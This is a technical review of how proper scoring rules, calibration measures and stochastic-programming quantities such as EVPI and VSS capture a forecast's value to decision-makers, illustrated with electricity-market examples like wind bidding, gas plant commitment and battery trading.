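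Hirsch and Ziel find that battery profits are not necessarily a strictly proper score, even when the owner optimises over joint price forecasts, and may only weakly distinguish good forecasts from bad ones. The proof that profit is a proper score also depends on the user taking the best action under the forecast. A trader who follows some other fixed rule can earn more from a wrong forecast than from the true distribution, as Hirsch and Ziel show for one popular battery rule.

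### Scores as averages of losses

For a yes-or-no event, let *g*(*p*) be the expected score of a forecaster who reports the true probability *p*. Savage's 1971 work led to a simple description of all proper scores in these terms: *g* is always a concave curve, and every concave curve belongs to some proper score. Where the curve is smooth, its height and slope determine the score, as Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023) set out in *U-Calibration*:

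$$S(p, 0) = g(p) - p\,g'(p), \qquad S(p, 1) = g(p) + (1-p)\,g'(p)$$

For example, the curve *g*(*p*) = *p*(1 − *p*) gives the Brier score. Apart from the sign, *g* is the same kind of curve as the best expected profit *V*(*p*), which is why scores correspond closely to decision problems.

The cost-loss model supplies the building blocks. A factory will lose 1 if the power price spikes and can protect itself for θ. Compared with a factory that has perfect foresight, it wastes θ if it pays for protection and no spike comes. If a spike catches it unprotected, it loses 1 − θ, because perfect foresight would have cost it θ anyway. Its loss from following the forecast *p* is

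$$\ell_\theta(p, y) = \begin{cases} \theta & \text{if } p > \theta \text{ and } y = 0 \\ 1 - \theta & \text{if } p \le \theta \text{ and } y = 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Under mild conditions, every proper score for a yes-or-no event is a weighted sum of these losses over factories with different protection costs, apart from a term that the forecaster cannot influence:

$$S(p, y) = \int_0^1 \ell_\theta(p, y)\, w(\theta)\, d\theta$$

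Schervish set out this result in 1989, and an earlier version dates from 1966. For the Brier score, the weight *w* is 2 everywhere. If the forecast gives an 80% chance of a spike and none occurs, every factory with a protection cost below 0.8 has paid for protection it didn't need. Integrating θ from 0 to 0.8 gives 0.32, and multiplying by the weight of 2 gives 0.64, the Brier score of the forecast.

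For the log score, the weight is 1/(θ(1 − θ)), so a factory with a protection cost of 0.01 counts about 25 times as much as one with a cost of 0.5. Schneider and colleagues call this weighting pathological because it is heaviest where one kind of error costs almost nothing and a fixed rule would be good enough for the user. They also call the Brier score's equal weights pathological, because they consider them uninformative. This second criticism is harder to accept, since equal weights seem a reasonable starting point for a forecaster who knows nothing about the users.

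Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, extended the result to forecasts of means and quantiles. For the mean, they describe an investor who can pay θ for an uncertain return. A power plant with running cost θ faces the same choice when the price is uncertain. Suppose the price forecast is 50 euros and the price turns out to be 60. Plants with running costs between 50 and 60 stay off, and each forgoes 60 − θ. Over all these costs, the losses add up to 50, which is half the squared error of 100. The mean squared error of a price forecast thus measures the losses of plants whose running costs are spread evenly over all possible prices. A single plant with a running cost of 55 loses money only when the forecast and the price fall on opposite sides of 55.

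A quantile forecast can be scored using bets with fixed stakes. Suppose a trader who bets loses 10 euros if the price stays at or below θ and gains 40 if it goes higher. The trader should bet when the probability of the higher price is above 20%, which is the same as the 80% quantile being above θ. Summing the losses over evenly spread values of θ gives the pinball loss at level 0.8.

### Murphy diagrams

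An average score doesn't show which users gain and which lose. Ehm and colleagues suggest plotting the average of ℓ_θ against θ, with one curve for each forecaster. They call the plot a Murphy diagram after Allan Murphy, who drew similar ones in 1977, although the idea goes back at least to Thompson and Brier in 1955. The area under each curve is half the Brier score. If one forecaster's curve is never above another's, the first forecaster is at least as good under every proper score.

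The two spike forecasters in the earlier cost-loss table have equal areas, but their curves cross at a protection cost of 0.5. A factory can find its protection cost on the horizontal axis and choose the forecaster whose curve is lower there.

With a finite record, analysts can check for dominance by comparing the curves at a limited set of points. For yes-or-no events, these points are the probabilities the forecasters announced. Dominance may still be rare. Ehm and colleagues drew the diagram for ten forecasters and 21 events, using artificial data made to resemble a public forecasting survey. Only three of the 45 pairs had one forecaster who was at least as good as the other at every threshold.

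Real data gave mixed results too. Over 186 quarters, professional forecasters predicted US recessions better at every cost ratio than a model based on interest rates did, and the advantage was statistically clear at low ratios. For inflation, each of two surveys did better at some thresholds, but neither had a clear advantage at any of them.

At the Stateline wind energy centre in the north-western United States, the team compared two methods of forecasting wind speed two hours ahead, over 5,136 hours in 2003. One was a space-time model and the other a simple autoregressive model, which extrapolates from past values. The actual speed was below the forecast 90% quantile 89.7% of the time with the space-time model and 90.9% of the time with the autoregressive model, so both were close to the target. The space-time model's forecasts were sharper, because its 90% quantiles averaged 9.2 metres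 per second and the autoregressive model's averaged 9.7. The Murphy diagram confirmed that the space-time forecasts were better at every threshold.

*Murphy Diagrams* (2017) develops a version for users who care about bad outcomes. It applies to forecasts of CVaR (called expected shortfall in the paper) made together with forecasts of the matching quantile.

### How much wind power to sell

A wind producer sells *q* megawatt-hours for one hour in the day-ahead auction, at a price *P*, and then produces *Y*. Suppose it has to sell any surplus at *s* euros below *P* and buy any shortfall at *d* euros above *P*. Its profit is

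$$\pi(q, Y) = P\,Y - s\,(Y - q)^+ - d\,(q - Y)^+$$

where⁺ means the amount if positive and zero otherwise. The first term does not depend on the sale, so the producer only has to minimise the expected cost of missing its output. Selling one more megawatt-hour saves *s* if output turns out higher than the sale and costs *d* if it turns out lower. At the best sale these balance:

$$s\,(1 - F(q)) = d\,F(q) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad F(q) = \frac{s}{s + d}$$

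The producer should therefore sell the quantile at level α = *s*/(*s* + *d*). This is the newsvendor problem, named after a vendor who must order newspapers before knowing how many people will want one.

The cost of missing the output is *s* + *d* times the pinball loss at level α, as Le Gal La Salle and colleagues point out. If *G* is the true distribution, the producer's regret is

$$(s + d)\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_G[L_\alpha(q_F, Y)] - \mathbb{E}_G[L_\alpha(q_G, Y)]\Big)$$

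with *q*_F and *q*_G the α-quantiles of the forecast and of the true distribution. For this user, excess pinball loss is regret in different units. The result requires *s* and *d* to be known in advance and positive. If the grid operator settles surpluses and shortfalls at one common price, the profit is a straight line in *q*, and the best sale is either nothing or the maximum.

Suppose output is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 megawatt-hours, a surplus costs 10 euros per megawatt-hour and a shortfall costs 40. The target level is 10/(10 + 40) = 0.2, so the best sale is 20 megawatt-hours. Forecast A is correct up to its 0.3 quantile, at 30, but its higher quantiles rise evenly to a maximum of 65. Forecast B is the true distribution shifted up by 10, so it runs from 10 to 110.

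The excess expected CRPS of a forecast *F* over the true distribution *G* is

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \big(F(x) - G(x)\big)^2\,dx$$

This is about 2.86 megawatt-hours for A and 0.97 for B, so B is better by the CRPS. But A has the correct 0.2 quantile, so its user makes the best sale, 20 megawatt-hours. The expected cost of the difference between sale and output is then 400 euros an hour, and A's regret is zero. B's user sells 30 megawatt-hours at an expected cost of 425 euros an hour, so B's regret is 25 euros an hour. A producer who always sells the mean output of 50 has an expected cost of 625 euros an hour. Compared with that, A is worth 225 euros an hour and B is worth 200.

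Other producers with the same output distribution can have the opposite preference:

| Surplus cost | Shortfall cost | Best sale | Sale under A | Sale under B | Regret under A | Regret under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €10 | €40 | 20 | 20 | 30 | €0 | €25 |
| €25 | €25 | 50 | 40 | 60 | €25 | €25 |
| €40 | €10 | 80 | 55 | 90 | €156 | €25 |

A is better for every target level below 0.5, and B for every level above it. The CRPS is twice the average pinball loss over all levels, so it measures the average result for producers who have the same total of the two costs and whose target levels are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If that total is 50 euros, average regret is 25 times the excess CRPS, or about 71 euros an hour for A and 24 for B. The CRPS therefore ranks the forecasts correctly for these producers on average, but not for the producer with costs of 10 and 40.

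### Fitting the score to the user

Real producers face imbalance costs that change from hour to hour, so a forecast's value to them depends on more than one quantile level. For piecewise-linear costs like these, Le Gal La Salle and colleagues propose a diagram with two layers. The first shows the percentage by which the forecast reduces the pinball loss at each quantile level, compared with a forecast based on past frequencies. The second shows the total of *s* + *d* over all the hours in which the user's target was at that level. A forecast is valuable if its large percentage reductions are at the levels where this total is large. The average of the reductions, weighted by these totals, summarises the diagram in one number.

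The team tested this on a simulated one-megawatt solar plant selling in the day-ahead market in 2017. In Portugal, where surpluses and shortfalls usually cost about the same, the weighted average saving was 69.7% with a probabilistic forecast and 67.4% with a point forecast. In France, where one of the two errors often cost almost nothing, the saving was 68.9% with the probabilistic forecast and 4.7% with the point forecast.

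These results assume that the operator knew the imbalance costs in advance, which real operators do not. The summary number is also an average of percentages, not the percentage saved on the whole bill. At extreme quantile levels, even someone using past frequencies loses very little, so a point forecast can do very badly in percentage terms without costing much money. The French figure probably exaggerates the financial gap.

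Forecasters can also build the weights into the score. One version of the CRPS weights the quantile levels and another weights the thresholds:

$$2\int_0^1 v(\alpha)\,L_\alpha(q_\alpha, y)\,d\alpha \qquad\text{and}\qquad \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} w(x)\,\big(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le x\}\big)^2\,dx$$

The quantile-weighted and threshold-weighted scores are both proper as long as the weights are never negative. In the wind example, forecast A scores as well as the true distribution if all the weight is on quantile levels below 0.3. Threshold weights suit a user interested in a certain range of outcomes, such as prices below zero. They do not help much with lopsided costs, because at each threshold the score still averages evenly over all cost ratios.

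A user's costs may be too complicated to turn into weights by hand. *Aligning the Evaluation of Probabilistic Predictions with Downstream Value* (Shahroudi, Komisarenko and Kull, 2025) trains a small neural network to learn the weights from a record of forecasts, outcomes and profits. The network stretches or compresses the outcome scale before computing the CRPS, which is equivalent to choosing threshold weights, and then rescales the result. The paper proves that a transformation of this type keeps the score proper if and only if the change of outcome scale is one-to-one and the rescaling of the score is linear with positive slope.

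Their main test was a newsvendor problem about buying tuna each month. They used Kendall's tau to measure how closely the rankings by score and by profit agreed. Tau is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for no relation and −1 for opposite rankings. Average tau on test data rose from 0.15 with the ordinary CRPS to 0.73 with the learned score. Perfect agreement was impossible because a newsvendor's profit depends on one quantile of the forecast, while a threshold-weighted CRPS depends on the whole distribution. The method also needs a representative record of past profits, and anyone who has one could compare the forecasts by profit directly. The learned score is most useful when each new run of the decision model is slow or takes a lot of computing power.

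Schneider and colleagues choose the weights by judgement instead. The analyst picks a family of decisions, states how likely the different costs are, and averages the losses using those probabilities. They tested such scores on a wind farm that bids in the day-ahead market only when its forecast is certain enough, and compared each score's ranking of the forecasting models with the ranking by payoff. The median Kendall's tau was −0.16 for the log score, 0.09 for the mean squared error, and 0.16 for both new scores, the best result in the test. But even the new scores were a weak guide to which model would earn the most, because their range from the 5th to the 95th percentile included negative values.

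### Forecasts for unknown users

A public weather service cannot fit its score to every user, but it can try to make its forecasts safe for all of them to act on. The usual check is the expected calibration error, the average gap between the announced probability and how often the event then happens. Schneider and colleagues prove that this error, unlike the Brier score, cannot be written as a weighted average of cost-loss users' losses.

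Calibration error can greatly overstate the harm to a particular user. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) gives an example in which a forecaster announces a 40% chance of rain on half the days and 60% on the others, but it rains on 20% and 80% of them. The calibration error is 0.2. People who take an umbrella whenever the probability is at least 50% lose nothing, because correcting the forecasts would not change what they do. Suppose the same forecasts were for price spikes, and a factory could pay 0.39 a day for protection or lose 1 in an unprotected spike. It would pay for protection every day. With corrected forecasts it would skip protection on the 20% days, and its average expense would fall from 0.39 to 0.295.

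Kleinberg and colleagues proposed U-calibration, which compares acting on the forecasts with acting on the best single probability for the whole period. The U-calibration error is the most by which the forecasts do worse in this comparison, under any proper score with values in a fixed range. If it is small, no user with bounded payoffs who acts on the forecasts does much worse than if they had known the long-run frequency from the start. Aiming only for a good Brier score does not guarantee this for every user.

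Their forecasting algorithm, which chooses its probabilities partly at random, keeps the expected total error over *T* days to the order of √*T*, whatever the sequence of outcomes. Over a period 100 times as long, the bound on the total grows tenfold, so the bound per day falls to a tenth. No algorithm can achieve this rate for the ordinary calibration error.

A forecast can pass this test and still cost its users money. Hu and Wu describe a forecaster who announces 25% on half the days, when the event never happens, and 75% on the others, when it always does. The U-calibration error is zero, but a factory with a protection cost of 0.2 pays for protection every day, as it would if it knew only the long-run frequency. It could halve its bill by reading 25% as "never". *Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration* (2026) adds that some users could beat the √*T* rate by running their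 own learning algorithm, so they might not want to rely on the shared forecast.

Hu and Wu's own measure, the calibration decision loss, is stricter. It is the most that any user with payoffs between 0 and 1 could gain on average by replacing each forecast probability with the frequency actually observed when that probability was announced. When it is low, every such user loses little by taking the forecasts at face value. The measure always lies between the square of the expected calibration error and twice that error. Hu and Wu also found an algorithm that reduces it at a rate of about log *T*/√*T* over *T* forecasts, which is close to the best possible.

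But a finite record can't give a reliable estimate of the calibration decision loss. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose probabilities are spread continuously between one third and two thirds. No probability occurs twice, so with hindsight one could "correct" each forecast to the actual outcome, 0 or 1. The true loss is zero, but the measured loss is at least 1/9 however long the record is.

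The proposed solution is for users to round each forecast before acting on it. They round up or down at random to a neighbouring point on a grid, with odds that keep the forecast's average the same, and then treat the rounded number as the true probability. A new measure is calculated from the rounded forecasts, and any user with payoffs between 0 and 1 could still gain at most four times its value by changing actions with hindsight. The error in estimating the measure shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*T*.

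Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, instead consider only corrections that keep the forecasts in the same order, so that a higher probability never ends up below a lower one. With this limit, a finite record is enough to estimate the loss. They also show that isotonic regression, a standard way of finding such a correction, comes close to the best order-preserving correction for every bounded proper score at once. The guarantee does not cover errors that only a change of order would fix.

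Most of these results are for yes-or-no events, whereas an electricity price has many possible values. Kleinberg and colleagues extend their algorithm to *K* outcomes, such as *K* price bands, but the bound on the total error grows to the order of *K*√*T*, and good calibration for each band does not guarantee a low error across all bands together. Full calibration becomes impractical with many outcomes. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) shows that a weaker condition, called decision calibration, can be enough for users who want the best guaranteed result. If they know only that the forecast meets this condition, no strategy has a better worst case than acting as if the forecast were correct.

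## How stochastic programming measures the value of a forecast

A company that already plans with an optimisation model can run the model with each forecast and compare the profits from the resulting plans, so it does not need a forecast score as a proxy for profit. Stochastic programming has two standard measures, one for the value of better information and one for the value of more careful planning, but only one of them is the value of a forecast.

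### Deciding now and adjusting later

In a two-stage program with recourse, the planner chooses an action *a*, then learns the outcome *y*, and then makes a second decision *z*, the recourse. The problem is

$$\max_a \Big\{ -c(a) + \mathbb{E}[R(a, Y)] \Big\}, \qquad R(a, y) = \max_{z \in Z(a, y)} v(z, y)$$

Here *c*(*a*) is the cost of the first decision, *v*(*z*, *y*) is what the second one earns, and *Z*(*a*, *y*) is the set of second decisions that are still possible. If the planner always makes the best second decision, the profit π(*a*, *y*) is −*c*(*a*) + *R*(*a*, *y*).

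Beykirch, Janke and Steinke (2022), in *Bidding and Scheduling in Energy Markets*, write out such a program for an operator with a power plant, storage, renewable output and customers to supply. The operator first decides what to bid in the day-ahead market, and later decides how to run the plant, use the storage and settle any remaining imbalance. If the forecast is a set of 1,000 scenarios, the program contains 1,000 copies of the later decisions but only one bid, because the operator must bid before knowing which scenario will happen.

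A smaller example is enough to define the measures. The owner of a 100-megawatt gas plant must decide whether to commit it before knowing the electricity price. Committing the plant means paying 1,000 euros to have it ready to run in a given hour. Once the price is known, a committed plant can produce anything from zero to 100 megawatt-hours, at a fuel cost of 50 euros per megawatt-hour. The price will be either 30 or 80 euros per megawatt-hour, with equal probability. At 80 euros, a committed plant earns 30 euros on each megawatt-hour, or 2,000 euros after the commitment cost. At 30 euros, it produces nothing and loses the 1,000 euros.

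An owner who plans for the mean price of 55 expects a margin of 5 euros per megawatt-hour on 100 megawatt-hours, which does not cover the commitment cost, so the plant stays off and earns nothing. An owner who solves the stochastic program commits every time and earns an average of 500 euros an hour. With perfect foresight, the owner would commit only when the price would be 80, and would earn an average of 1,000 euros an hour.

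### EVPI and VSS

The expected value of perfect information, or EVPI, is the gap between perfect foresight and the stochastic program:

$$\mathrm{EVPI} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max_a \pi(a, Y)\big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[\pi(a, Y)]$$

The value of the stochastic solution, or VSS, is the gap between the stochastic program and the mean-value plan *ā*, which would be best if the outcome were certain to equal its mean:

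$$\mathrm{VSS} = \max_a \mathbb{E}[\pi(a, Y)] - \mathbb{E}[\pi(\bar a, Y)]$$

For the plant, both are 500 euros.

Neither the expected value of perfect information nor the value of the stochastic solution can be negative, because a planner with perfect foresight could still choose the stochastic plan every time, and a planner who solves the stochastic program could still choose the mean-value plan. Madansky (1959) set out this ordering in *Some Results and Problems in Stochastic Linear Programming*, calling the first planner's situation "wait-and-see" and the second's "here-and-now". Most of the literature minimises costs, so its inequalities are reversed.

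Avriel and Williams (1970), in *The Value of Information and Stochastic Programming*, described the EVPI as the most that a company should spend on any investigation of the future. The EVPI is often too laborious to calculate exactly, so they derived bounds on it. Morris and Thompson (1980), in *A note on the “value” of bounds on EVPI in stochastic programming*, complained that researchers kept improving the upper bounds, which seemed to them "a problem without an application", and asked for lower bounds instead. Their complaint seems too harsh, since an upper bound below the price of a forecast shows that the forecast isn't worth buying.

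In *The value of the stochastic solution*, Birge (1982) studied the other gap, the VSS. Companies rarely used stochastic programs because they were so complex, and Birge wanted to know what they would gain by solving one. The paper gives bounds on the VSS that can be computed by solving only smaller programs.

The two measures need not move together. Suppose the plant's mean price stays at 55 euros while the two possible prices move apart:

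| Possible prices | Mean-value plan | Stochastic plan | Perfect foresight | VSS | EVPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €40 or €70 | €0 | €0 | €500 | €0 | €500 |
| €30 or €80 | €0 | €500 | €1,000 | €500 | €500 |
| €20 or €90 | €0 | €1,000 | €1,500 | €1,000 | €500 |

Wider price swings make planning for the mean more expensive, but here they don't change the value of perfect information. In a standard textbook example, a farmer allocates land to crops before knowing the yields. Gamma-opt's course notes, *Measuring the quality of 2SSP solutions*, give an expected profit of $108,390, an expected value of perfect information (EVPI) of $7,016, and a value of the stochastic solution (VSS) of only $1,150.

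The VSS can also be zero when information is valuable. In an example of Madansky's, a factory ships goods at 1 dollar each before knowing demand, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 70 and 120, and covers any shortage by buying locally at 2 dollars. Shipping the mean demand of 95 is the best plan, at an expected cost of 107.50 dollars. Perfect foresight would cut the cost to 95 if the factory had plenty of stock. (Madansky gives it only 100 items, which the figure of 95 ignores. With that limit, the cost would be 99.)

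*Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis* shows that the EVPI can seem negative when a program has a chance constraint, which allows a plan to fail with some small probability. Suppose a supplier must be at least 90% sure of meeting each day's demand. Without a forecast, it can hold too little stock for the tenth of days with the highest demand. Once it knows the day's demand, any plan that falls short is certain to fail, so the supplier must meet demand every day, at a higher cost. The guarantee that information cannot hurt does not apply here because the forecast has changed which actions are allowed.

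### What goes wrong when companies plan for the average

The mean-value plan for the gas plant does not account for the owner's freedom to reduce output when the price is low, so its profit forecast is too low whenever it commits the plant. If the high price has a probability of 80%, the mean price is 70. A model that uses only the mean then predicts a profit of 1,000 euros, but the plant averages 1,400.

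When quantities are uncertain instead of prices, the error is usually in the opposite direction, and it can be large. In an example from *Analyzing the quality of the expected value solution in stochastic programming* (Maggioni and Wallace, 2012), a furniture company has to buy materials and make its products before it knows demand. If it plans for average demand, it makes 150 desks and 125 tables and expects a profit of 4,165 euros, because the plan assumes that everything sells. Once the uncertainty in demand is counted, the average profit from that plan is only 865 euros. The stochastic plan makes 50 desks and 110 tables and earns an average of 1,142 euros. The VSS is the difference between these two averages, 277 euros.

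In the second case, an electricity producer decides which generators to keep running for the next period. Mean demand is 300 megawatts, and the mean-value plan keeps four small units on and switches off the large ones. But demand is never close to the mean. In eight of the 20 equally likely scenarios it is at least 520 megawatts, and in the other twelve it is at most 180. Under the mean-value plan, the producer has to restart large units when demand is high, at 16,000 euros each. The stochastic plan keeps three large units running as well as the four small ones, which reduces the expected cost from 127,878 to 115,478 euros. The VSS is 12,400 euros, about 10% of the cost.

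Maggioni and Wallace also test whether a bad mean-value plan contains anything useful. One test bans everything that the plan leaves at zero and then optimises the rest. The remaining loss lies between zero and the VSS. The furniture company loses nothing, because the best plan, like the mean-value plan, makes no chairs. The electricity producer loses the full 12,400 euros, because its mean-value plan excludes the large units. A second test treats the mean-value plan as a minimum and lets the stochastic program add to it. The electricity producer then reaches the best plan, but the furniture company gains nothing because it has already bought too much. A company that cannot solve the full stochastic program could use such tests on a smaller version to learn which parts of the mean-value plan to trust.

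For linear programs in which only quantities such as demand are uncertain, Madansky proved that the mean-value plan's predicted profit is at least as high as the average profit with perfect foresight. The result also appears in *Inequalities for Stochastic Linear Programming Problems*. The difference between the plan's predicted profit and the profit it actually earns on average is therefore an upper bound on both the VSS and the EVPI, and it can be calculated without solving a stochastic program. The bound can be very loose. For the furniture company it is 3,300 euros, about twelve times the VSS.

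### One distribution or two

The value of the stochastic solution (VSS) compares two ways of using the same distribution, but measuring a forecast's value requires comparing decisions based on different distributions. The VSS can therefore be large when the forecast is worthless, or small when the forecast is valuable.

If *p* is the probability of the high price, committing the gas plant has an expected profit of

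$$2000\,p - 1000\,(1-p) = 3000\,p - 1000$$

The owner should commit whenever *p* is above one third. Suppose a calibrated forecaster gives a probability of 80% on half the days and 20% on the others. The owner commits on the 80% days, earning an average of 1,400 euros, and stays off on the rest, so the average over all days is 700 euros. A second calibrated forecaster gives 60% on half the days and 40% on the others. Both probabilities are above one third, so the owner commits every day and earns an average of 500 euros, the same as with no forecast.

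An owner who looks only at the mean price needs it to be above 60 euros, which requires a *p* above 60%. The table shows average profits for both kinds of owner:

| Announced chance of the high price | Owner plans for the mean price | Owner uses the whole distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 50% every day | €0 | €500 |
| 60% or 40% | €0 | €500 |
| 80% or 20% | €700 | €700 |
| 100% or 0% | €1,000 | €1,000 |

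At a forecast of exactly 60%, an owner who plans for the mean expects running the plant to break even; in the table, this owner leaves it off. The difference between the two profit columns in each row is the VSS, averaged over that row's forecasts. The change in profit down a column is the value of the forecast. The VSS is zero with the 80/20 forecaster because both methods give the same decisions. Planning for the mean costs money only on days when the forecast is between one third and 60%.

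Suppose the owner starts with the mean price and no daily forecast, then adopts both the 80/20 forecaster and stochastic programming, and profit rises from 0 to 700 euros. If the owner adopts the forecast first, it adds all 700 euros and stochastic programming adds nothing. If the owner adopts stochastic programming first, it adds 500 euros and the forecast adds 200. Because the split depends on the order, we can't tell from a study that changes both at once how much of the gain came from the better forecast.

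It helps to separate the distribution that the planner uses from the one that produces the outcomes. Let *Q* be the forecast and *P* the true distribution. A decision that is best under *Q* earns, on average,

$$J(Q, P) = \mathbb{E}_{Y \sim P}[\pi(a_Q, Y)]$$

The regret from using *Q* is *J*(*P*, *P*) − *J*(*Q*, *P*), and the value of *Q* compared with a baseline forecast *Q*₀ is *J*(*Q*, *P*) − *J*(*Q*₀, *P*). The VSS is the regret from using a very crude forecast that puts all its probability on the mean of *P*.

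### The value of the right distribution

EVPI and VSS both assume that the distribution is correct, but a planner's distribution may be wrong. Delage (2015), in *Value of Stochastic Modeling*, gives this as one reason to doubt that a stochastic model will be worth the effort of building it. Cagnolari (2017), in *The Value of the Right Distribution for the Newsvendor Problem*, introduced the term "value of the right distribution" for the regret from optimising under a guessed distribution when outcomes follow a different one.

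*The Value of the Right Distribution in Stochastic Programming* (Maggioni, Cagnolari and Bertazzi, 2019) calculates the extra expected cost of planning with the wrong distribution for a shop that orders stock before knowing demand and then pays for any surplus or shortage. If demand is actually uniform between zero and some maximum, and the shop plans with a particular exponential distribution cut off at that maximum, its expected cost is at most 28% above the minimum, whatever the prices. The worst case occurs when the stock itself costs nothing and the best order is at about the 80% quantile of demand.

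They also compared seven demand distributions between 0 and 200 units, under nine combinations of costs. When demand was really uniform, planning with a normal distribution of mean 100 and standard deviation 10 raised the cost by 23% on average, and by 61% in the worst combination. With a standard deviation of 50, the average increase was 3%. Too wide a guess could also be expensive, as planning with the uniform distribution raised the cost by 39% when demand really had a standard deviation of 10. Averaged over all the possible true distributions, the normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 raised the cost the most, by 15%, and the one with a standard deviation of 50 raised it the least, by 5%.

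A planner who doesn't know the true distribution cannot calculate this regret, but can calculate what it would be under each candidate distribution. This helps the planner find a guess that does tolerably well under all the candidates. If the candidates don't include the true distribution, however, a risky guess can look safe.

### How large regret can be

If the forecast is close to the true distribution, regret should be small, and there are bounds that make this precise. They begin by splitting regret into three parts:

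$$\begin{aligned} J(P,P) - J(Q,P) ={}& \big(\mathbb{E}_P[\pi(a_P, Y)] - \mathbb{E}_Q[\pi(a_P, Y)]\big) \\ &+ \big(\mathbb{E}_Q[\pi(a_P, Y)] - \mathbb{E}_Q[\pi(a_Q, Y)]\big) \\ &+ \big(\mathbb{E}_Q[\pi(a_Q, Y)] - \mathbb{E}_P[\pi(a_Q, Y)]\big) \end{aligned}$$

The middle part is never positive, because *a*_Q is the best action under *Q*. The other two compare the expected profit of one fixed action under two distributions. The total variation distance TV(*P*, *Q*) is the largest difference between the probabilities that *P* and *Q* give to any event. If *D* is the gap between the highest and lowest possible profit, changing the distribution can change the expected profit of a fixed action by at most *D* times this distance. So

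$$\text{regret} \le 2D \cdot \mathrm{TV}(P, Q) \le D\sqrt{2\,\Delta_{\log}}$$

where Δ_log is the forecast's excess expected log score over the true distribution, in natural logarithms. The second step is Pinsker's inequality. It guarantees that a forecast with a nearly perfect log score has little regret for any user whose profits are bounded.

The bounds are often much larger than the actual regret. For the gas plant, *D* is 3,000 euros. If the true probability of the high price is 50% and the forecast is 40%, the total variation distance is 0.1 and the first bound is 600 euros. The bound from the log score is about 606 euros. The actual regret is zero, because the owner commits the plant at either probability. With a forecast of 30%, the first bound is 1,200 euros and the regret is 500 euros.

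Total variation also ignores how far apart two outcomes are. If the true price can be 30 or 80 euros and the forecast has 31 or 81, the two distributions share no outcomes, so the distance between them is 1, its maximum, and the bound is useless. The same happens whenever a finite set of scenarios approximates a continuous distribution.

The Wasserstein distance *W*(*P*, *Q*) fixes this. It treats probability as a pile of sand and measures the least average distance that one has to move it to turn *P* into *Q*. Suppose that a change of 1 euro in the price never changes the profit of any action by more than *L*. Then the same three-part argument gives

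$$\text{regret} \le 2L \cdot W(P, Q)$$

The gas plant produces at most 100 megawatt-hours, so *L* is 100 euros. The forecast of 31 and 81 euros is 1 euro away from the truth, so regret is at most 200 euros, though it is actually zero.

There is a link to the CRPS. For a single price, the Wasserstein distance is the area between the two cumulative distribution curves, while the excess expected CRPS is the integral of the squared gap between them. If all prices lie in a range of width *B*, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

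$$\text{regret} \le 2L\sqrt{B \cdot \Delta_{\mathrm{CRPS}}}$$

with Δ_CRPS the excess expected CRPS. The square root weakens this guarantee. To halve the bound, a forecaster has to cut the excess CRPS to a quarter.

These bounds are loose because they must hold for every problem with the same *D* or *L*, including one whose decision changes exactly where the forecast is wrong. They also grow in proportion to the distance, while regret often grows with its square. In the earlier wind example, a producer with a surplus cost of 10 euros and a shortfall cost of 40 used a forecast that was too high by 10 megawatt-hours. The Wasserstein bound on its regret is 2 × 40 × 10 = 800 euros, but the regret was 25. Close to the best sale, the gain from selling slightly more nearly cancels the extra risk, so halving the error would have cut the regret to about 6 euros.

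When the forecast changes slightly, profit is usually more stable than the decision. The gas plant's owner switches from staying off to committing as the forecast probability passes one third, but if the forecast is 33% and the true probability is 34%, wrongly staying off costs only 20 euros on average. For convex problems in which every first decision leaves some workable recourse, Romisch and Schultz (1993), in *Stability of Solutions for Stochastic Programs with Complete Recourse*, showed how to bound the change in the best decisions too. Their result does not cover the gas plant, because its on/off decision makes the problem non-convex.

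### Finding the part of a forecast that matters

A planner deciding which forecast to improve needs more than one overall distance. Gatsis, Topcu and Pappas (2015), in *Value of forecasts in planning under uncertainty*, treat a forecast as a list of limits on the unknown distribution, such as "the probability of output below a sixth of capacity is between 5% and 15%". The planner chooses the action with the best expected profit under the worst distribution that satisfies all the limits:

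$$G(\varepsilon) = \max_a \; \min_{F \in \mathcal{F}(\varepsilon)} \; \mathbb{E}_{Y \sim F}[\pi(a, Y)]$$

Here ε is the list of limits and ℱ(ε) is the set of distributions that satisfy them. Solving the problem also produces a dual variable λᵢ for each limit. If the forecaster tightens limit *i* by Δᵢ, the guaranteed profit rises by at least λᵢΔᵢ. Gatsis and colleagues propose tightening the limit with the largest λ, solving again, and repeating until the gains become small. They do not prove that this sequence of improvements is the best.

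In their example, a wind producer earns 1 for each unit it bids and pays 1.6 for each unit it fails to deliver. The forecast gives upper and lower limits on the probability that output will fall in each of six equal bands. The best bid is about 67% of capacity. The dual variables for the upper limits are 0.66, 0.39 and 0.12 for the first three bands, starting from the lowest, and zero for the top three. The producer should therefore pay first for a better estimate of the chance of very low output, because shortfalls are largest there. Slightly lowering the upper limits for the top three bands would not raise the guarantee, but raising their lower limits would, because that leaves less probability for low output.

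But the dual variables measure guaranteed profit, not forecast value. Suppose the gas plant's owner knows only that the probability of the high price is between 40% and 60%. The worst case is 40%, so committing guarantees an expected profit of 200 euros. Narrowing the range to between 45% and 55% raises the guarantee to 350 euros. If the true probability is 50%, the narrower range adds nothing to expected profit, because the owner commits in both cases and earns 500 euros on average.

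### Plans with more than two stages

A battery owner may decide at noon whether to buy power, knowing the noon price but not the evening one. When decisions alternate with new information like this, two forecasts can give almost the same price paths and still lead to very different profits.

Suppose the noon price is always 50 euros and the evening price is 30 or 80 with equal probability. A lossless battery that buys every noon and sells every evening earns an average of 5 euros per megawatt-hour. Now suppose the noon price is 50.01 before an evening at 80 and 49.99 before an evening at 30. Each price path has changed by only 0.01 euros, so the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of paths is tiny. But the owner can now infer the evening price from the noon price, so they buy only at 50.01 and earn about 15 euros per megawatt-hour on average over all days.

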